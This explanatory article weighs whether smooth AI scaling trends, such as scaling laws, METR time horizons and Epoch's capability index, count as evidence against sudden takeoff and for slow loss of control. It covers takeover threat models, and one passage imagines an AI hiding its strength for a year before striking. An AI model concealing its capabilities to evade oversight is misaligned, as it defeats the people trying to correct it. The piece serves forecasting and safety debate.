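# Smooth scaling trends as evidence about sudden AI takeoff and slow loss of control

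## The argument and the terms it uses

In discussions of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond that of any human. Researchers who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last, with some picturing days and others many years. The speed matters because a sudden takeoff might leave people only one chance to build the system safely, while a slow one would give them time to correct mistakes but also to hand over control gradually.

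The main new evidence in this dispute comes from the way AI systems have improved. Their gains have mostly followed curves that researchers can predict from computing power and time, and some people read those curves as a clue to how takeoff will go. Their argument has three steps:

1. Gains from computing power have been predictable. When developers train a model with more computation, its error falls by roughly the amount that a fitted formula, called a scaling law, gives in advance. Scores on many tests of ability have also climbed steadily.
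2. A sudden takeoff would lead one to expect a different record, with long stretches of little progress and then a jump.
3. Belief should therefore move away from a sudden takeover by a runaway system and towards a slow loss of control, in which human influence over events shrinks over years or decades without any single seizure of power.

Published versions of the argument usually contain only part of it. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as an example of continuous progress and adds that the same trends might extend to AI that transforms society. Scott Alexander links slow progress to competition in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes that political and economic competition among many actors would shape the outcome of a slow takeoff more than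 any one actor's choices.

### Where the dispute comes from

The idea of runaway AI progress is much older than the scaling curves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and could build an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He favoured it, provided the machine stayed docile, and opened the essay by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

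The speed of the intelligence explosion became a separate subject of debate in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, in which many people invent many things over decades and no single moment marks the change. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

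Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be scanned copies of human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, took up the gradualist side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, published in February 2018, he argued that people would build slightly worse versions of a very powerful AI first, and that those versions would already transform the world. He also proposed a test of the disagreement, predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even the slow side was forecasting unprecedented economic growth. When Christiano debated Yudkowsky in 2021, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

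### Speed and continuity

The words "fast" and "slow" have caused much confusion because writers define them differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts reproduces, called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasted months or years, and "fast" if it lasted minutes to days. Much of what Christiano called slow would count as moderate on that scale. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The AI forecaster Thomas Larsen lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he wishes the field relied on less.

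Treating speed and continuity as separate questions removes some of the confusion. Speed is how much changes per month or year, and continuity is whether the change follows the earlier trend. A discontinuity is a jump well above what that trend predicted, and researchers usually measure it in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best score on a test has risen by ten points a year, and a new system beats the old record by fifty points overnight, the discontinuity is about five years. CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise, and sketches all four combinations of slow or fast change with continuous or discontinuous change.

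A nuclear chain reaction is an example of a fast continuous process. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started a self-sustaining reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, describes the experiment using k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. As the team withdrew the control rod in steps, the radiation rose and levelled off each time, until the last step brought k to 1.0006. The neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes for the twenty-eight minutes that Fermi let the pile run. It grew about 16,000-fold in that time without any sudden jump.

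Yudkowsky cited Fermi's nuclear pile as a source of discontinuity, and he had a point, because anyone who had seen only the earlier plateaus in neutron activity would have forecast another. But Fermi had done the calculation and announced beforehand that the next rise would not level off. So whether a process breaks with its trend depends partly on which trend the forecaster had in mind and whether he understood what was driving the process.

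The usual example of a slow process that breaks its trend is human evolution. Modern humans took about seven million years to evolve from the common ancestor with chimpanzees. On Yudkowsky's account, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the step to humans brought language, mathematics and eventually nuclear weapons. Christiano doubts that the case carries over to AI, since evolution was not selecting for skill at technology and AI companies are. Seven million years is slow in calendar time, but it is a small part of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, and Alexander calculates that the same share of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year. For the question of control, calendar time is the relevant measure, because legislatures and courts do not speed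 up when the technology does.

A sudden takeoff, called "foom" in the older debate, contains a discontinuity. A fast continuous takeoff has no jump, but progress speeds up until years' worth of it happens in months. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, describes a version of fast takeoff in which the cognitive abilities of AI systems grow rapidly but smoothly for several years, while physical technology barely changes at first and then advances by centuries within months or less. The two kinds of takeoff could therefore look much alike to people who watched only physical technology, such as batteries and spacecraft.

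### How people would lose control

The speed and continuity of AI progress do not determine how people would lose control, but they make some ways of losing it more likely than others. In a sudden takeoff, the first AI to take off may leave all others far behind, so that the outcome depends largely on that system and whoever runs it. A slower takeoff tends to give rivals time to catch up, which keeps power spread among several companies and states. This is why sudden takeoff is usually associated with a seizure of power, and slow progress with an unplanned erosion of human influence.

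Whether AI abilities grow smoothly or suddenly does not determine whether humans lose control gradually or all at once. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's position with an imagined AI that has an IQ of 200, doubling every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it wanted to do so, it would have good reason to hide its strength for a year and then act. The catastrophe would be sudden even though the AI's ability had grown smoothly. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that AI could advance far more rapidly in 2027 than in earlier years, yet he expects humanity to gradually lose the ability to change course, passing a point of no return somewhere along the way.

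Christiano's views show why these questions should be kept separate, because one can hold that weaker systems always come before stronger ones and still see a high risk of losing control within a few years. He is the leading gradualist in the takeoff debate, yet in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that people would be powerless to stop them. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in a rapid intelligence explosion people would quite likely become unable to control the systems "at some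 point during that process" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Loose wording is also a problem. In November 2026, forecasters wrote that humanity might soon no longer be in control of its future. In response, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people used such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is the best-known account of slow loss of control, in which AI replaces the human labour and thought that keep institutions responsive to people.

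The table sets out the three scenarios with the catastrophe that writers most often attach to each.

| Scenario | Shape of progress | Catastrophe usually attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | A jump far above the earlier trend | One AI system, or the group that runs it, seizes power before anyone can respond |
| Fast continuous takeoff | No jump, but years of progress come to fit into months | AI systems take over, or people misuse them, while laws and oversight lag behind |
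| Slow progress | No jump, and change spread over years or decades | Competing firms and states hand over work and decisions until people have little influence left |

The middle row covers more than one kind of disaster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would follow if a century of technological progress took place in a decade. They list AI takeover among the challenges, along with highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power and the lock-in of particular values. They argue that these are dangerous together because human institutions rely on long deliberation and slow trial and error, and would not have time for either.

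### When an observation favours a hypothesis

Step 2 of the argument is a claim about evidence. An observation favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. Suppose a colleague comes to work either by bicycle or by bus, and on rainy days she arrives wet 80% of the time when she cycles and 20% of the time when she takes the bus. If she arrives wet on a rainy day, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, so her wet coat favours the bicycle by four to one. She could still have taken the bus. If she cycles on only one rainy day in ten, the odds that she cycled are one to nine before anyone sees the coat and four to nine afterwards, which is a probability of about 31%. Seeing her laptop, which she brings every day, would not change the odds, because its likelihood ratio is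 one.

### Where people reject the argument

Few people deny step 1 outright. The disagreement is about how much the regularity covers, because a formula that predicts a model's error does not by itself predict what the model will be able to do.

Yudkowsky rejects step 2. He expects business more or less as usual until AI is good enough to improve AI, and a sharp break after that. If so, a smooth record up to now is about as probable on his view as on Christiano's, so it does little to favor either one. Hanson and Christiano accept step 2. They think that technologies rarely arrive without weaker versions coming first, and that AI's record fits this pattern.

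People who expect a fast continuous takeoff can accept both premises and still reject step 3, because it treats evidence that progress is continuous as evidence about its speed. They expect a fast takeoff because of a feedback loop, which Alexander explains in another post on Astral Codex Ten. If a programming assistant does 1% of the work of creating the next AI, progress hardly changes. Later systems might do 5% of the work, or 50%, and an AI that can do anything humans do could do all of it, in millions of copies that work faster than people. Christiano takes this possibility seriously. In the second of his lectures, he said that self-improvement "could cause rapid acceleration", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

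Those who worry most about a slow loss of control accept the conclusion of step 3, but their case hardly depends on the premises. It rests on competition, which pushes firms and governments to rely on AI wherever it is cheaper or better than people. That pressure would exist even if the scaling curves were not smooth.

Step 3 also faces an objection that does not depend on the pace of AI. If a sudden takeover becomes less likely, other outcomes must become more likely, but they need not be catastrophes. Some of the probability may go to futures in which a slow takeoff gives people time to test weaker systems and win governments' support before the dangerous ones arrive. Some may go to futures with no takeoff. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, suspects that most sceptics of extreme AI risk expect no takeoff, with AI making research modestly faster or just keeping it going at the old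 pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

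## How predictable the gains have been

The strongest evidence that AI progress is predictable concerns the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. During pretraining, when the model learns from a very large body of text, developers adjust it to lower the loss.

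### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in three quantities: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of text, and the computing power, or compute, used in training. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always changes the output by the same percentage. Some of these relations held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

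The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula that separates the effect of a model's size from the effect of its data:

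L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. From more than 400 training runs, the team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. These exponents look much larger than Kaplan's 0.05 partly because they apply only to the loss above E.

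DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same compute, but the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94. DeepMind built that smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

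The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, reconstructed DeepMind's data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Even so, developers have forecast successfully with such formulas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

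### Smoothness over time depends on spending

A scaling law relates loss to compute rather than time, so loss falls steadily from year to year only if compute keeps multiplying. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that compute has grown three- to fourfold a year. At 3.5 times a year, an exponent of 0.05 gives an annual cut in loss of about 6%. If compute grew by only 40% a year, the same law would give a cut of less than 2%, and a chart of progress against time would flatten even though the law still held.

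The post predicts that this will happen eventually, because continuing the expansion after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Physical limits may take effect sooner. To give each new generation of models a hundred times the compute of the last, with two years between generations, developers would need to increase their capacity tenfold every year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that even the richest companies need time to build data centres on that scale.

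Training compute has not risen with every release, either. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, attributes this to post-training, the later stages in which a model learns from examples and from feedback on its own attempts. OpenAI had found that post-training could produce large gains, but applying it to a bigger model would have taken more testing and data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. It therefore focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still far more capable than GPT-4.5.

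### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. A model could therefore improve steadily on average while a given skill appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases that looked like this. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

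Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the grader accepts it only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right half the time will answer correctly about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per token, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. Accuracy per token may have climbed gradually throughout, but anyone who looked only at complete answers would have seen almost no progress and then a surge.

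When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, most of the sharp rise in its scores disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

This explains many of the jumps but does not make them unimportant, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. The explanation is most useful to forecasters, who can use a gradual measure to anticipate a skill, but only if someone has already thought of the skill and found such a measure for it.

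Later research partly supports both positions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that giving small models extra training on a task made the skill appear earlier in scaling. In some cases, this let them predict whether the skill would emerge in a model trained with up to four times the compute.

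A model's combined score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its score on any one task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated test scores across a tenfold increase in compute. His forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points on average for a combined score, and by about 18 points for individual tasks. A new model can therefore do surprisingly well or badly on many tasks even when the overall trend is smooth.

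### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gave the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on internal code they had not seen in training. Such public data on a company's pretraining progress is rare. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, on average.

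GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's code was about 0.99, and GPT-4's was about 0.91. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. A later model's loss was about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1. At Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly 40 times the compute, though the exponent for OpenAI's code may well be different.

Progress between these values was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the plot as showing that pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. This is a change of slope in one company's pretraining, and it may look sharper than it was. Mowshowitz says a change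 in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have distorted the plot, and reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

Perplexity also misses much of the progress made in those flat years. Models learned to work through a problem in writing before answering it, which made them far more capable without lowering their perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. He adds that developers use different test data, that perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Near its lowest possible value, small improvements in perplexity might go with large improvements in ability.

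His account of mathematics resembles the older reports of emergence. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and important results began to come one after another when it switched to the model with a perplexity of about 0.76. He writes that it was not at all clear in advance that such abilities would appear at those levels of perplexity. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Even the people who know the curve best can predict perplexity better than they can predict the abilities that come with it.

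### Time horizons

Many people rely on METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to chart what models can do rather than how well they predict text. Ordinary tests are a poor basis for a long trend because models soon reach the top score, and researchers must switch to harder tests whose scores are not comparable. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses the time tasks take humans as a common scale.

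Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains METR's method for general readers. METR took tasks from software and related fields, ranging from one-second steps to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and estimated how long skilled people need for each. Then it gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A model that completed 80% of quarter-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks would have a horizon of about one hour, because the curve uses a logarithmic time scale, on which one hour is midway between the two lengths.

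The table gives METR's estimates for some well-known models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. Models since 2024 have improved faster. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would multiply the horizon by about 17 in a year. Later estimates are closer to four months, or a factor of 8 a year.

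Recent values are also very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers nearly four doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at the recent rate, so a sizeable jump could go undetected. The interval is wide because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail, and it needs such tasks to find the limit of their ability. When Mythos Preview completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, METR again cautioned that measurements at that level were noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* from Faster, Please!.

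In November 2026 METR updated its evaluation with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on some tasks whose results a computer can check, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

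Critics have long argued that the original tasks were too tidy. METR rated tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts notes that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group of people. These objections cast more doubt on the length of the horizons than on the direction of the trend. For example, if the human times are all too long by the same factor, correcting them shortens every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged.

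A slower trend in real work would be a more serious problem, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own research show one. He writes that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Four months is a short period, but the finding fits METR's results on judgement.

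### Epoch's index and the test of curves

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also gets around the problem of short-lived tests, by combining results from dozens of tests into one score per model. It uses a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who have taken different exams. Each test has a difficulty b and a slope a, each model has an ability θ, and the expected score is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The expected score is one half when ability equals difficulty. A model that does well on hard tests receives a high θ even if it never took the easy ones. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

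Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. For models without the new reasoning methods, the rate was about 6 points a year from early 2023 to early 2025. GPT-5 landed almost exactly on the faster line, despite its modest training compute.

A better test of the trend came in September 2026. Epoch had fitted its line to record-setting models up to June, using data it downloaded on 1 September. Its forecast for 3 September was 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that day. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, reports that the model scored 166. The forecast was less than a point too low, a difference of about two and a half weeks of progress at the recent rate.

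Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had examined the shape of progress more formally in April. It compared eight curves on four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two measures that Epoch built, one from mathematics tests and one from the WeirdML V2 set of machine-learning problems. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are numbers to fit.

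| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a single break | Constant except at the break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
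| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve will always fit old data well, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. It also checked whether the ranking changed when it removed single observations or short stretches of data.

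Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single line fit best. This may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for, or because Epoch had only about a year of earlier data in which to detect a change.

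The result is good evidence that progress sped up, and weaker evidence about how it will continue. Several of the accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two lines on individual measures, and Epoch AI states that it cannot determine a precise rate of growth. Two straight lines and the early part of a steeper curve look much alike over three years. The three measures that accelerated also lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can therefore train by automatic trial and error. High scores do not guarantee competence in other work. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, yet when Epoch gave them and four other models real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

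### Reasoning models

The change of slope in 2024 coincides with OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Epoch cautions that developers were using more compute on each answer at about the same time, so the data cannot isolate one cause.

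The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a jump in an overall trend, but the jump is small. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above its line for other models, or roughly nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. The prediction intervals around the two lines overlap on that date, so the true jump could be smaller or larger. The faster pace afterwards has added much more. Over the next two years the reasoning line rose by about 28 points, while the older line would have risen by about 13.

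METR's data allow a different interpretation. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed four times in five, seemed to rise quickly when developers expanded reinforcement learning and then return to its earlier slope at a higher level. That would make the episode a one-off gain spread over a year or so. The post's author wanted more data before accepting this, because the 50% horizon did not show the same slowdown, but also thought progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of training compute and developers could no longer multiply it cheaply. Growth in the ECI had not slowed by September 2026.

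### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and its ability to break into computer systems caused alarm. Whether it was ahead of the trend depends on which index is used. Epoch AI had not published a score for it when Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but outsiders had converted Anthropic's results to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which Todd thought was slightly too high. Epoch's trend line gives 159.6 for early April, with an interval from 156.7 to 164.2, so even 161 would have been within the expected range.

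On Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, by contrast, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, which put it about four months ahead of schedule. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more tests of programming and of long independent tasks, while Epoch's index depends more on mathematics at the top end.

A single model can greatly change the slope of a fitted trend. Anthropic estimated how much its progress had sped up by placing a break in the trend at different earlier releases. The estimated speedup was a factor of 1.9 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. The gap between these estimates is a reason to be cautious about both.

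Todd considers four explanations. Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it could not repeat. Models might have learned to plan and correct errors in general, which would keep the faster pace going. Or AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He finds the fluke and the extra compute most plausible, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model.

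On this evidence, Mythos was at most a small jump on one company's index, though it may also have changed the slope of that index. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. But METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, which also counted unreleased models, put the company's recent pace at about 1.9 times the earlier one.

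### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

The most dramatic numbers of 2026 come from single tests. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the model must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives the company's figure as 98.6%. The foundation's two scores, for the same model on the same day, differ by 37 points because of the surrounding software alone.

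FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch, followed a similar course. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because between them Epoch corrected the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43.

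In both cases one test went from failure to near-saturation, which can happen without any jump in general ability because the curve behind the ECI is S-shaped. Epoch's trend rose by about 16 points between the two FrontierMath results. If the test had a slope of about 0.4 per point, that steady rise would be enough to carry the score from 5% to nearly 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%. Astra's ECI is 11 points higher, so a slope of about 0.5 would account for its result on the standard software. Two scores per test cannot prove that the underlying skills grew evenly, but they do not require a sudden change either. ARC-AGI-3 had also existed for less than six months, too short a time to establish a trend that Astra could have broken.

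Mathematics may still have moved ahead of other skills. Jaeho Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics-only version of the index, four points above its general score. On the software engineering version it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

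## The case that smooth progress makes a sudden takeoff less likely

Steady progress in the past is a guide to the future only if its causes are likely to last. Gradualists, who expect takeoff to come without a jump, think AI progress has been steady because it takes a very large number of small improvements, and many well-funded groups compete to make them. Neither of these causes has to change as systems become more powerful, so they expect progress to stay continuous.

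### Many small contributions

Hanson bases his comparison with the industrial revolution on how innovation usually works. Groups learn from one another's small improvements, so a single team rarely finds an idea good enough to put it far ahead of everyone else. He views intelligence similarly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes insect intelligence as largely the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated environments. If human intelligence works the same way, no project can discover one trick that supplies all of it.

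Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, estimates much less than a 1% chance that one AI system will suddenly outgrow all others while its goals change radically. He argues that this would require several rare things at once. The technology would have to advance in one large lump, improve abilities broadly, and stay secret inside one project for a long time. Hanson also thinks owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable system would probably notice such a change in its goals.

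If each of those three features belonged to one technology in ten, and the features were independent, one technology in a thousand would have all three. They are probably not independent, because a method that improves many abilities is more likely to produce a large advance and gives its owner more reason to keep it secret. Language models also show that one method can improve many abilities, since models of the same basic kind now translate, write programs and prove theorems. Hanson's case therefore depends mainly on advances staying small and knowledge spreading quickly.

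### A slightly worse version first

Christiano's argument that weaker versions come first makes no assumption about what intelligence is. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build, so if many groups are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, someone will build it first. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the same reasoning, Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself before AI that is great at it.

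The argument depends on competition. Alexander imagines a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, its sales leap from almost nothing to millions. The leap is possible only because the company spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money. Christiano thinks AI companies are unlikely to be so careless, because any simple change that made their products ten times better would be worth a fortune.

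A weakness of this argument is that few people may be working on a particular approach, even in a crowded field. Many people were working on flight when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but most of them were interested in balloons and airships. Gradualists reply that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a large industry people notice it and invest before it catches up. Outsiders could then forecast when the new approach would overtake the old one, but only if they could see the progress of both.

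### The output-doubling test

Christiano made the argument testable by forecasting that world output would complete a doubling over four years before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubled. If the two periods could overlap, the forecast would be trivially true, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles, provided output doesn't shrink in the other three years. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

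The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for past periods that would fail an extended version of this test, in which output doubles without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. He found two such periods, at roughly the time of the agricultural revolution, though estimates of output that far back rest mostly on estimates of population. The period from 1300 to 1600 was nearly a third. Output doubled in those three centuries but had not doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before. It had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, however, so a slower doubling had come first.

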